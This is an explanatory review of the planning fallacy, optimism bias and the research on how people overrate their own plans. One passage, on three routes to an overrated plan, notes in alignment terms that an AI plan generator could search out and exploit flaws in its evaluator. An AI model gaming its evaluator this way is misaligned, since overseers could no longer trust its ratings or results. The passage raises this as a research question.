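# The planning fallacy, optimism bias, and whether people exploit their own judgement when they plan

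## What does it mean to overrate a plan of one's own?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned despite knowing that most similar projects ran late or over budget. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the late 1970s, and researchers have since found it in student theses, tax returns, household chores and railways. People often confuse it with several closely related ways of overrating a plan. Kahneman liked to explain the planning fallacy with an episode from his own career.

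In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. He and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the passage at length. The team had met for about a year and had made real progress when Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months they would need to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams that had built a curriculum where none existed, and to say how much longer they had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than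 ten. He saw nothing that made the present team better than the others, and thought it slightly below average in resources and potential.

The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. Kahneman adds in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his later book, that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and that nobody ever used the textbook. He names the expert as Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, and reports that Fox's first estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

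The story is thin evidence. The 40% is one man's recollection, produced on the spot, and the 1993 text rounds it up a few lines later to "an even chance of failure". In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) admitted that he had told the story so many times that he no longer knew whether he remembered the event or the story. He has also called the accuracy of Fox's estimate of seven to ten years a fluke that should not count in favour of the method behind it. The story is still useful for comparing two kinds of forecast, because the same man made both within a few minutes.

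The estimates on the slips came from what Kahneman calls the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case and the steps of the plan. The team knew how many chapters it meant to write and how long the first two had taken, and the more cautious members probably added a few months for safety. Fox's answer about the other teams gave an outside view, a forecast based on how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. The reference class was easy to find here (other teams writing new curricula), but it often isn't. Planners of large projects have since developed a formal procedure, reference class forecasting, that centres on finding it.

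Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had made the same distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a research report that they published as a journal article in 1979. They called the two approaches "internal" and "external" and tied each to a type of information. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information is knowledge of how outcomes vary across cases of that type. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky separated distributional information from a Bayesian prior, which is whatever one believed before the latest evidence came in. Distributional information is defined by what it describes rather than when it arrives, so a person may learn it last, as Kahneman's team did.

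The details of a case are real information, so taking an inside view is not a mistake in itself. For some questions, such as Kahneman and Tversky's example of the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, there is little else to go on. The inside view becomes a problem when a forecaster has the record of similar cases and leaves it out.

### The planning fallacy and its neighbours

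Kahneman and Tversky (1979) introduced the planning fallacy with the example of scientists and writers, who underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, credited the 1979 article and defined the fallacy as a "confident belief that one's own project will proceed as planned", held while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late. The fallacy therefore requires both an optimistic forecast for the current project and a realistic belief about past ones. A first-time novelist who allows six months and needs two years has made a bad forecast, but if she knew nothing about how long novels take, she has not committed the planning fallacy.

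Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who carries a stuffed briefcase home every Friday, intending to finish everything in it, though he knows he has never got past the first job or two on previous weekends. They rightly call his two beliefs "seemingly contradictory", since any one weekend could be an exception. The beliefs conflict only over a run of weekends, because he predicts an exception every time. Similarly, a single late project proves little about its planner, who may have had bad luck, so the claim that people overrate their plans is a claim about the average.

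Fox fits the definition slightly awkwardly. When Kahneman told the story in 2007, someone in the audience suggested that Fox, the dean, had written down two years only to be tactful. Kahneman disagreed, saying that Fox had all the information he needed to see that his estimate was ridiculous but had never connected that information with the estimate. Fox therefore counts as a case of the planning fallacy only if "knowing" includes knowledge that a person has but does not bring to mind. The rest of the team fits even less well. As far as the story goes, they had no idea how other curriculum teams had fared when they filled in their slips, and once they heard, they seem to have stopped forecasting rather than gone back to believing in two years.

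In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman widened the planning fallacy to cover planners who underestimate time, costs and risks and overestimate benefits. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses this definition to explain why public works cost more and deliver less than their promoters forecast. By the same definition the curriculum team made two errors, since its book came late and then did no good. But the wider use of the term tends to leave out the condition that planners know how earlier projects went. *Policy and Planning* describes planners in the grip of "delusional optimism" who spin scenarios of success, and does not require that they have this knowledge. Without that condition, the planning fallacy is hard to tell from optimism in general.

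Optimism bias is the general tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence warrants. It can occur without a plan, as when someone expects to stay healthier than their habits justify. Kahneman, in an extract from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), describes people who see the world as kinder than it is, their own qualities as better than they are and their goals as easier to reach. According to Buehler and colleagues, the planning fallacy is distinct because it combines an optimistic judgement about the current task with a fairly pessimistic theory about such tasks in general. The academic with the briefcase, unlike a plain optimist, believes that he usually doesn't finish on time, yet he still expects to finish this weekend.

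In Kahneman and Tversky's report, overconfidence means giving too narrow a range, which is a stricter sense than the everyday one. If people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the population of a country, the true value should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies that they cite, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. A forecaster whose ranges are far too narrow can miss on the high side as often as on the low, so he can be overconfident without being optimistic. Another may be optimistic despite giving a wide range, because he centres it months too early.

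Bias is also distinct from accuracy. Bias is the average error, where early and late finishes offset each other, while accuracy depends on the typical size of the error in either direction. Someone who alternates between finishing ten days earlier and ten days later than predicted has no bias, but predicts any single job less accurately than someone who always finishes four days late. A correction can remove the bias from a set of forecasts and leave them just as inaccurate as before.

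Some planners know that their figure is too low. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes of forecasting errors into delusion, deception and bad luck, and put the planning fallacy under delusion. In deception, politicians, planners and project champions understate costs and overstate benefits on purpose, so that their project is funded instead of a rival's. Delusion and deception can look identical from outside. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late, at 102 million Australian dollars against a first budget of seven million. Buehler and colleagues open their paper with it as the reputed champion of all planning disasters. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe that first budget as a political one, which the government of New South Wales set low to get the building approved before an election. If they are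 right, we can learn rather little about honest misjudgement from this overrun.

Asking forecasters does not settle whether their underestimates are honest errors either. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that forecasters who explain their own misses mention strategic misrepresentation, bad weather and changes of scope, but do not mention optimism bias as a main cause. Psychologists would reply that people cannot report a bias they do not notice in themselves. Kahneman and Tversky give a better reason to think that honest error is real: people frequently underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it, and a penalty would have stopped anyone who was doing so deliberately.

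### Three routes to an overrated plan

An honest planner can overrate a plan, and splitting planning into two jobs helps show how. A plan generator proposes plans, and it may be a person, a part of a person's thinking, a team or a program. A plan evaluator judges how well a proposed plan will turn out. When a ministry reviews a contractor's bid, different people do the two jobs, and they know and want different things. A person who does both jobs brings the same knowledge and wishes to each. If I have forgotten about a strike that will delay my building materials, I will leave it out of the schedule and won't notice that it is missing when I check.

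V is what a plan is really worth, and E is the evaluator's rating of it. The upward error, E − V, is the amount by which the rating exceeds the worth. Suppose someone is choosing among three plans, each really worth 10.

The simplest possibility is that the evaluator overrates every plan equally. It rates each of the three at 13, and whichever one the person picks will turn out 3 worse than its rating. A man who never counts the time it takes to park will underestimate how long an errand takes, no matter which errand he runs.

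Choosing the highest-rated plan can lead to the same disappointment even when the evaluator is right on average. Suppose three plans are each worth 10 but are rated 7, 10 and 13. The person takes the plan rated 13 and is again disappointed by 3. Similarly, a couple who draft five holiday itineraries will overrate some and underrate others, and the one that looks best is more likely than the rest to be one they overrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it arises from the ordinary practice of choosing the option that looks best.

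The remaining route to an overrated plan is to search for the evaluator's errors. Suppose the evaluator rates all three plans correctly but overrates plans of some other kind, and the generator searches for plans of that kind. It finds a fourth plan, worth 4 but rated 13. A plan that scores highly because it triggers an error in the evaluator is an adversarial input. For example, a woman might know that her monthly budget check leaves out yearly fees. She wants a gym membership she cannot afford, so she looks for a contract that puts most of the price into a yearly fee, because the check will pass it. She is exploiting her own evaluator. If she had come across the same contract by chance and approved it, she would have spent the same money, but she would only have suffered from the evaluator's error.

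The size of the disappointment doesn't show which of these happened. In the first two cases the person ends up with a plan rated 13 and worth 10, and telling the cases apart requires looking at the rejected plans. An evaluator that errs on everything has overrated those too, while under pure selection the ratings are right on average across the whole set. Directed search is easier to recognise from how the planner responds to a correction. If the couple are told that they misread a ferry timetable, they will be grateful and choose another itinerary. The woman already knows that her budget check leaves out yearly fees, and if the check is fixed and she still wants the membership, she may look for another gap. The routes can also combine, since an evaluator that overrates every plan will still overrate some more than others.

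Kahneman's team looks mostly like a case of evaluator error. At that meeting they were estimating how long one plan would take, not choosing among several, so selection had little opportunity to bias the estimate, although it may have played some part a year earlier when they took up the project. Nobody was looking for a schedule that would fool the group. They failed in a different way after hearing Fox's answer. "Facing a choice, we gave up rationality rather than the enterprise," Kahneman wrote. They ignored a better evaluation, which is different from exploiting an evaluator.

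Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have a practical reason to ask which of the three applies. Some proposed designs have one component that suggests plans and another, the evaluator, that rates them. If the first component searches only for high ratings, it can exploit any flaw in the evaluator, and a more capable search will find more flaws. People routinely plan with faulty evaluators. If, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues, they do so without exploiting them, then a capable planner need not exploit its own evaluator, and an AI planner may not need an error-free one.

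## How far do people overrate their own plans?

To measure how far someone overrates a plan, a researcher needs a forecast and a record of the outcome, preferably kept by someone other than the forecaster. Buehler and colleagues had both in the first of their five studies. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, all in the last term of an honours thesis, and asked each for their most accurate prediction of when they would hand it in. They also asked for the dates the student would expect if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The coordinator of the thesis course recorded when each thesis came in.

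| Forecast | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by that date | Average miss, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% | 28.2 days |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 22.6 days |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% | 23.2 days |

The students took an average of 21.6 days longer than their best guesses, an overrun of almost two thirds. The true average is higher, because this figure leaves out four students who had still not submitted when the records ended two semesters later. Most surprisingly, more than half of the students missed even their worst-case dates, which a student should miss only if things go worse than she thought possible.

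Most of these students were probably less than three weeks late. Buehler and colleagues describe a cluster of errors within five or ten days of the predicted date, almost nobody who finished early, and a long tail of very late theses that pulled up the average. Students who predicted later dates than their classmates generally did finish later, and the correlation between forecast and outcome was .77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none). So an evaluator can be much too favourable and still rank plans roughly correctly, which may be enough for choosing between them. But the correlation is across students, so it doesn't show whether any one student could have ranked several plans of her own.

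Buehler and colleagues designed their second study partly to check whether the students had been naming dates they hoped for, or dates that would impress the interviewer, rather than dates they expected to meet. They asked 104 undergraduates to name two jobs they intended to finish within a week, one for their courses and one not ("fix my bicycle", "clean my apartment"), predict when they would finish each, and say how certain they were. They told some of the students that the purpose was to test how accurate people's predictions are, and told the others only that they were studying what students do during the year. If people were giving optimistic dates to look good, those who were told that the study tested accuracy should have been more careful.

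Both groups were equally optimistic. The course projects took an average of 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8, and the other jobs took 9.2 days against 5.0. On average, the students were 74.1% certain of finishing the course projects on time, but they did so for only 37.1% of them. For the other jobs they were 69.9% certain and finished 42.5% on time. Students who were merely hoping to finish on time would have had no reason to report such high certainty, so these figures suggest that they believed their forecasts. The evidence is weaker than in the thesis study because the students themselves reported when they had finished. The average delay for the other jobs is also slightly understated, because it excludes the 16 of 78 that were still unfinished at the end of the term.

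Students in this study were mostly late by their own forecasts, not by an outside deadline. Sixty-two of them had an outside deadline for their course project, on average 12.9 days away. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Losing most of the free week they had planned on mattered, but about 81% still met the deadline. The size of the error also depends on the set-up. In a third study, where students wrote down the deadline before making their forecast, they overran the forecast by only about a day.

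### Hours of work and dates on a calendar

In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler calls the planning fallacy "remarkably robust". He reports that it occurs in groups as well as individuals, and across cultures. Conscientious people finish earlier than procrastinators do, but both typically underestimate how long they will need.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen read the evidence rather differently. Their review, *From Origami to Software Development* (2012), covered research on how people judge the time a task will take, both in psychology and in engineering and management, where such judgements are called effort estimation. Summarising that review in a later book, *Time Predictions* (2018), they put the typical error at 20–30% and reported no general tendency to predict too much or too little time. In laboratory versions of everyday tasks, people's predictions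 were unbiased on average. Even in software development, which is notorious for delays, professionals were unbiased on small tasks or allowed too much time for them. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen looked only at projects of at least 100 working hours, they found the expected optimism, with a median overrun of about 20%.

Some of the disagreement arises because people were predicting different things. The Norwegian book is mainly about how many hours of work a job requires, while Buehler and colleagues asked for the day on which the job would be finished. In their fourth study, the job was a computer tutorial that needed about an hour, and students who had a week or two to do it took between six and seven days on average. A student could know exactly how long the tutorial would last and still be wrong about the day, because she started later than she meant to or because something else came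 up. Much of the error in the student studies may therefore come from students misjudging the rest of their week.

The length of a job also matters, because a long project has more steps that a planner can forget and more time in which something can go wrong. Laboratory tasks are short and contain few surprises, so Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen do not treat the lack of bias in laboratory estimates as evidence about ordinary life. They add that people are more likely to start a job if they think it will be quick. When a longer forecast puts people off starting, we never learn how wrong it was.

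Their last explanation is arithmetical. A job planned for two hours can run six hours over, but it can finish at most two hours early. Suppose a plumber allows two hours for each of five jobs, and they take 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6 hours. The median job takes exactly as long as he predicted, and as many finish early as late. A researcher who reports the median will therefore find no bias, even though the plumber planned ten hours of work and it took thirteen and a half. A claim that people underestimate how long work takes needs to specify whether it concerns the typical job or the total.

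In some settings, people reliably allow too much time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mention cases in which finishing late has strong consequences, such as angry customers waiting for their food. The restaurant case suggests that a penalty for lateness can make forecasts too long. I would not rely on it heavily as evidence of what people believe, since a cook who tells customers forty minutes may privately expect thirty.

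People do tend to run late, but the tendency is less general than the word "fallacy" implies. There is good evidence that people finish jobs they fit in around the rest of their lives later than they predict, and that large projects take more hours than planned. There is little sign of the tendency in short, self-contained tasks.

### The same job seen by someone else

These findings don't show whether it matters that the plan is one's own. Perhaps anyone who looked at those theses would have guessed 34 days. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their fifth study, which makes it the most important one for this question.

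They took 41 students from the tutorial study who had made their forecasts without special instructions, and matched each with three observers of the same sex, recruited from 123 new students. Every observer learned the student's age and subject, the instructions for the tutorial, the deadline, and the student's own forecast. One of the three also read the thoughts the student had written down while making the forecast, another read the student's account of how close to the deadline he or she had finished similar assignments, and the third read both. Each observer then predicted when the student would finish the tutorial, and the computer had logged the actual time.

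The owners predicted an average of 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted an average of 8.5. Those who had read only the owner's thoughts, including the forecast and the plan behind it, predicted 8.0 days, still 2.5 more than the owners. Those who saw only the past record predicted 8.8, and those who saw both predicted 8.7. The differences between the three groups of observers are small, and the statistical support for them is marginal.

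Ownership was not the only difference between owners and observers in the tutorial study, because the owners also had more information. The students wrote down little more than one thought each, so an observer who had "the owner's thoughts" usually had a sentence or so. The owner also knew which afternoons were free and how much he disliked computer tutorials. The study does show that the gap doesn't depend on the observer having seen a bad track record, since it was nearly as large without one.

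Of the observers who saw only the owner's thoughts, 58.5% mentioned something that might get in the way, compared with 9.8% of the owners. Buehler and colleagues suggest that this is because the owner had to plan how to get the tutorial done while also evaluating that plan, whereas the observer only had to judge whether the forecast was credible. This seems plausible to me, but the design can't rule out that some of the extra caution came from the question itself. Handing people a stranger's forecast and asking what they think will really happen invites them to doubt it.

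The observers did not forecast more accurately than the owners. On average, the observers' predictions were 1.7 days too late and the owners' were 1.3 days too early. Ignoring direction, the observers missed by 2.7 days and the owners by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The observers' predictions correlated with the actual finishing times about as well as the owners' did (.51 to .64, against .60).

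Observers probably guessed too late partly because of this particular tutorial. The owners recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but this time they finished considerably earlier than that. Observers seem to have paid more attention to the deadline than owners did. When it was two weeks away, observers predicted 11.7 days and owners predicted 7.4, while students with that deadline in the tutorial study as a whole took 9.1. Buehler and colleagues expect that observers would guess too early if the owner finished later than usual.

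Owners' and observers' estimates differed by three days, but the owners were off by only 1.3 days, so treating the observers' estimate as the truth would have more than doubled the owners' apparent error. Researchers often have to compare people's view of their own plans with a more detached view because no outcome is available. Such comparisons exaggerate the overrating whenever the detached view is too pessimistic.

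### Whether the plan will work

A plan can also fail to achieve its purpose, and the best evidence on how well people predict this for their own ideas comes from a study of circus professionals. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 of them to forecast how successful new acts would be with audiences, and compared the forecasts with the responses of 13,248 audience members. According to an article by Lee (2016) for Stanford's business school, where Berg was a professor, his team collected more than 150 videos of acts from creators around the world. Each professional watched ten and predicted how much the audience would like, share and financially support them.

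The creators overestimated their own acts, but they judged other people's acts more accurately than the managers who decide what goes into a show, especially when an act was unusual. Managers tended to undervalue novel acts in favour of conventional ones, although most of them had once been creators.

This comparison has an advantage over the tutorial study, because the creators judged both their own work and other people's. They judged other people's circus acts well, so a lack of skill can't explain why they misjudged their own. Berg also ran a laboratory experiment that helps to separate the effect of making things in general from the effect of having made the thing being judged. He randomly assigned some people to think up new product ideas and others to describe criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked the same four products, which consumers had already judged. Those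 who had thought up ideas were more likely to put the best product first. Generating ideas therefore seems to make people better judges of other people's ideas, though they still misjudge their own.

Some of the overestimation in the circus study may be the optimizer's curse rather than a bias in favour of one's own work, because creators presumably contributed videos of acts they thought well of. Berg found that creators overestimate their own acts, but the study's design doesn't measure how much of this comes from the choice of acts.

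In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two thirds of them by starting the firm and most of the rest by buying one. The median owner had been in business for a year and was working 60 hours a week or more, and about half had invested at least $20,000. The researchers asked owners to rate the odds that their business would succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and the average answer was 8.1. Of the owners, 81% put their chances at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. When they rated the odds for "any business like yours", the average fell to 5.9.

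Across the whole sample, 68% of owners rated their own chances of success above those of similar businesses, and 5% rated them below. Of the 939 owners who answered both questions and considered their own success certain, 308 gave businesses like theirs a 50% chance or less. This resembles the planning fallacy, except that it concerns the chance of success rather than the time a task will take.

Cooper and colleagues had no outcomes for these firms at the time, so they compared the answers with earlier studies of business survival, in which between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands after five years. Against those figures the owners' average of 8.1 looks far too high, but the comparison is rough. A thriving shop that is sold counts as having changed hands, and the survey question did not define success or set a date for it. The sample also leaves out businesses that had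 already folded, and a firm that has survived its first year probably has better prospects than a new one. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 has a weakness also seen in the tutorial study, which is that owners may have been too gloomy about their rivals as well as too hopeful about themselves. These points make the overestimate smaller but don't remove it, because I can't see how any of them would make success certain for a third of new businesses.

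In the same survey, Cooper and colleagues found that badly prepared owners were as confident as well-prepared ones, which seems a more damaging result. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience, partners and starting capital, together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. The thesis students were too optimistic, but those who predicted late dates did finish late. To the extent that the nine factors predict who succeeds, the owners' forecasts contained almost none of that information.

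The survey is also limited as evidence of how the overrating came about, because it reached the owners after they had committed themselves. Cooper and colleagues think that much of the optimism may be post-decisional bolstering, in which people rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. An owner who now says 10 in 10 may have said 6 in 10 on the day she signed the lease. Her higher rating would then be a result of her choice, so it couldn't explain why she went into business.

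In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, describes an informal exercise that tested people at an earlier stage, while they were still deciding whether a plan was good enough to try. He was testing a planning workshop and used Baba Is You, a puzzle game that players normally solve by moving things around and seeing what happens. He told participants to work out a complete solution before they touched anything, and to give a probability for each step. Three junior alignment researchers each decided that a level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, and put the chance that it held at about 70%. When it proved false, they each found another assumption and gave it roughly 70% again. Each researcher did this three times, and all nine assumptions were false. Only one of them lowered a later estimate, to 60%.

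This is an anecdote involving very few people, and the nine forecasts are not independent tests, since each person made three of them on one puzzle. Raemon reports that a later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One of them solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. The exercise had no observers, so we can't tell from it whether a stranger would have rated the same plans lower.

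It is still useful because the participants explained aloud how they got to 70%. They said they would not normally have thought the assumption likely, but they raised its probability because the plan depended on it. This reasoning is less foolish in a puzzle than elsewhere, since somebody designed the level to be solvable, and if only one assumption makes it solvable, that assumption must be true. Their mistake was to treat the solutions they had thought of as the only ones. The same reasoning would be worse in a research project, where a solution may not exist.

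### Misjudging work that is already done

A trial with software developers gives some reason to doubt that people see the errors in their forecasts once the work is done. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. A random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with them. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this would mean expecting to finish in about an hour and a half but taking nearly two hours and twenty-five minutes.

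Even after doing hours of the work themselves, the developers still believed that the tools had made them faster, when the tools had actually slowed them down.

The trial is not quite a test of the planning fallacy, because the developers misjudged the difference between two ways of working, and a person can get that difference wrong while predicting the total time for a job fairly well. Outside experts also expected the tools to speed the developers up, so the error was not limited to people judging their own work. There was some reason to expect a speedup. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated from a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. METR's figure is for experienced people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025,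 and it does not measure the effect of AI tools in general or of later ones.

The trial adds an estimate made after the work. If Kahneman's expert had misremembered how long other curriculum teams took, his outside view would have been no better than the estimates on the slips of paper. A developer who mistakenly thinks that her last twenty jobs went quickly will use that belief in her next forecast and feel that experience supports it.

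## Is there a general optimism bias behind it?

People who overrate their plans might be optimistic about everything that concerns them, in which case their optimism about plans would need no separate explanation. Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases". Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) quote and dispute this claim in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Most of the evidence for a general bias comes from studies in which people compare their own chances with other people's. More recent evidence comes from experiments on how people react to good and bad news. Critics argue that both methods can make unbiased people look optimistic.

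### Comparing oneself with the average person

The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the comparative method in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. In a typical later study, students rate how likely they are to get heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely).

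Any one student may be right to circle −2, perhaps because she is fit and has long-lived grandparents. But the members of a group can't all be less at risk than the group's average, so researchers expected unbiased answers to average zero. For bad events the average is usually below zero, which they took as evidence of optimism.

In a critique that reused Weinstein's title, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased people can produce the same result for purely statistical reasons. Harris and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Suppose 100 people know for certain whether they will get it. The six who will get it circle +3, the highest option. The other 94 know that their risk is below average, and might cautiously circle −1. The total is 18 − 94 = −76, so the average is −0.76. A researcher would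 conclude that the group is optimistic, although nobody in it has made a mistake. The six would each have to circle about +16 to bring the average to zero.

A longer scale reduces this problem, and Harris and colleagues cite a study that found less apparent optimism on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4. Small samples also create a problem on any scale. A class of 25 should contain 1.5 future lung cancer patients on average, but about 55% of classes that size will contain one or none. Most small studies will therefore have too few of the people whose high answers should balance everyone else's. With a long enough scale, the occasional class with four or five future patients would make up for this over many studies, but any single small study is more likely to look optimistic than pessimistic.

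Real people have only hints about their future, such as a family history of a disease. They also tend to overestimate how common rare diseases are, because a guess about a very small number has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose that a disease strikes 5% of people but everyone believes it strikes 10%, and that 80% of those who will get it have a family history, compared with 20% of those who won't. Someone who reasons correctly from the 10% figure will estimate her own risk at about 31% if she has a family history and 3% if she doesn't. Since fewer people have a family history than would if the disease really struck 10%, their estimates of their own risk average only 9.2%. These people are too pessimistic about the disease, but they would be classed as optimists in a comparative study because 9.2% is less than the 10% they assign to the average person.

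These effects are all stronger for rarer events, so rare good events offer a test. Most people won't experience them, so the same statistics will make unbiased people look pessimistic, while genuine optimists should still rate their chances above average. Few researchers had made this comparison properly, because the bad events in their studies were mostly rare and the good ones mostly common. Weinstein's good events, for example, included owning a home and living past eighty. According to Harris and colleagues, in the few studies that did vary how common the events were, people rated their chances below average for rare events and above average for common ones, whether the events were good or bad.

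Other psychologists explain this pattern by egocentrism. When people think about a rare event, they notice that it is unlikely to happen to them and forget that it is just as unlikely to happen to anyone else. That would be a real mistake, but not one caused by wishful thinking. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

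This is a strong case against the comparative method, though it doesn't show that people are realistic. The objection also doesn't apply to every comparison. The business owners that Cooper and colleagues surveyed rated their own chances of success well above those of similar businesses. If success means keeping a business for five years, it is a good outcome that most owners don't reach, so the statistical effects should have made the owners look pessimistic. Their confidence needs another explanation. They may have been truly optimistic, or the survey may have missed firms that had already failed.

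### Good news and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, looked instead at how people revise their estimates. They scanned the brains of 19 volunteers while asking them to estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, the volunteers saw the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again. If the average risk of cancer is 30%, for example, someone who first said 40% has received good news and might lower their estimate to 31%, while someone who first said 10% has received bad news and might raise theirs only to 14%.

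Of the 19 volunteers, 15 changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For every ten extra points of error in a first estimate, the volunteers moved about seven points further after good news and about three after bad. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so the difference wasn't due to forgetting the bad ones. In the more optimistic volunteers, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of the bad surprises less closely.

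If people revise their beliefs like this when they plan, they would learn more from each early finish than from each late one, and could stay too optimistic through a long series of delays. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the volunteers were reacting to statistics about other people rather than to their own past results.

*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argues that this asymmetry is also a statistical artefact. One of its objections is that researchers can mistake good news for bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) defends the original finding but illustrates the objection well. Suppose a man puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% and the chance for someone like him at 40%, then learns that the true figure for people like him is 30%. A researcher would record this as bad news because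 30% is higher than 10%, but it is good news for the man because robbery is rarer than he thought.

He should revise his estimate by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. He first put his own odds at 1 to 9 and other people's at 2 to 3, so he thought his odds were a sixth of theirs. If he still has reason to think so, he should take a sixth of the new odds of 3 to 7, which gives 1 to 14, or just under 7%. He was right to lower his estimate, but the researcher expected it to rise towards 30% and will conclude that he resisted bad news.

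Shah and colleagues applied several methods of analysis to five experiments and found no optimistic updating. They also included good events, and people updated more when they learned that these were less likely than they had thought, which is the opposite of what an optimist would do. However, they concluded that every available method of testing for optimistic updating had important weaknesses and that no robust test yet existed. This limits what their own experiments can show.

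Garrett and Sharot replied that misclassification is too rare to matter. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014), they had already asked people about both their own risk and the average risk, as had a separate research group. When each group classified the news by comparing it with people's estimates of the average, the asymmetry in beliefs about personal risk remained. However, the 2014 paper found that prior beliefs could explain a similar asymmetry in people's estimates of how common misfortunes are in the population.

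Garrett and Sharot also questioned the experiments with good events. Shah and colleagues had made up the frequencies of some of these events. The events included receiving a present at some point in one's life, which most people will put close to 100% and can't raise much further. Most frequencies in two of the experiments were also low. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guessed at random and then moved a random distance towards the figure they were shown. With those low frequencies, the simulated people looked optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones, as Shah's participants had.

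This happens because random guesses that are too high usually miss a low figure by more than guesses that are too low, which leaves more room to move down than up. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, found this imbalance across Shah's experiments. For good events, the bad news differed from people's first estimates by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and the good news by 7.3.

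The simulation weakens Shah's evidence against the bias, but it also confirms that the task can produce apparent optimism in people who have none. How far a study can be trusted therefore depends on how well it balances its figures. Garrett and Sharot asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past four weeks, then chose 54 events whose frequencies centred on 50%. They tested 142 other people in a new experiment. For bad events, people moved their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For good events, they moved them by 8.7 and 7.8. Both differences were statistically significant, though the one for good events was less than a point. Garrett and Sharot had also excluded 56 of their 200 recruits for possible depression, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Marks and Baines also found optimistic updating with good events included,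 in a study of 51 people that used half of Shah's events.

### Events that are neither good nor bad

In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested how people update their beliefs about events they consider neutral. Optimism can't explain why people would update more in one direction about such events. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they found what looked like biased updating, but the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

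Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, pointed out that Burton and colleagues had left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined analysis. Garrett and Sharot added it and reported that three of four measures no longer showed a bias. That slightly overstates the case, because the three p values were .06, .06 and .07, just above the usual threshold of .05, and the fourth measure still showed a clear effect. Their more serious objection is that the frequencies again averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, an imbalance Garrett and Sharot had warned about in 2017.

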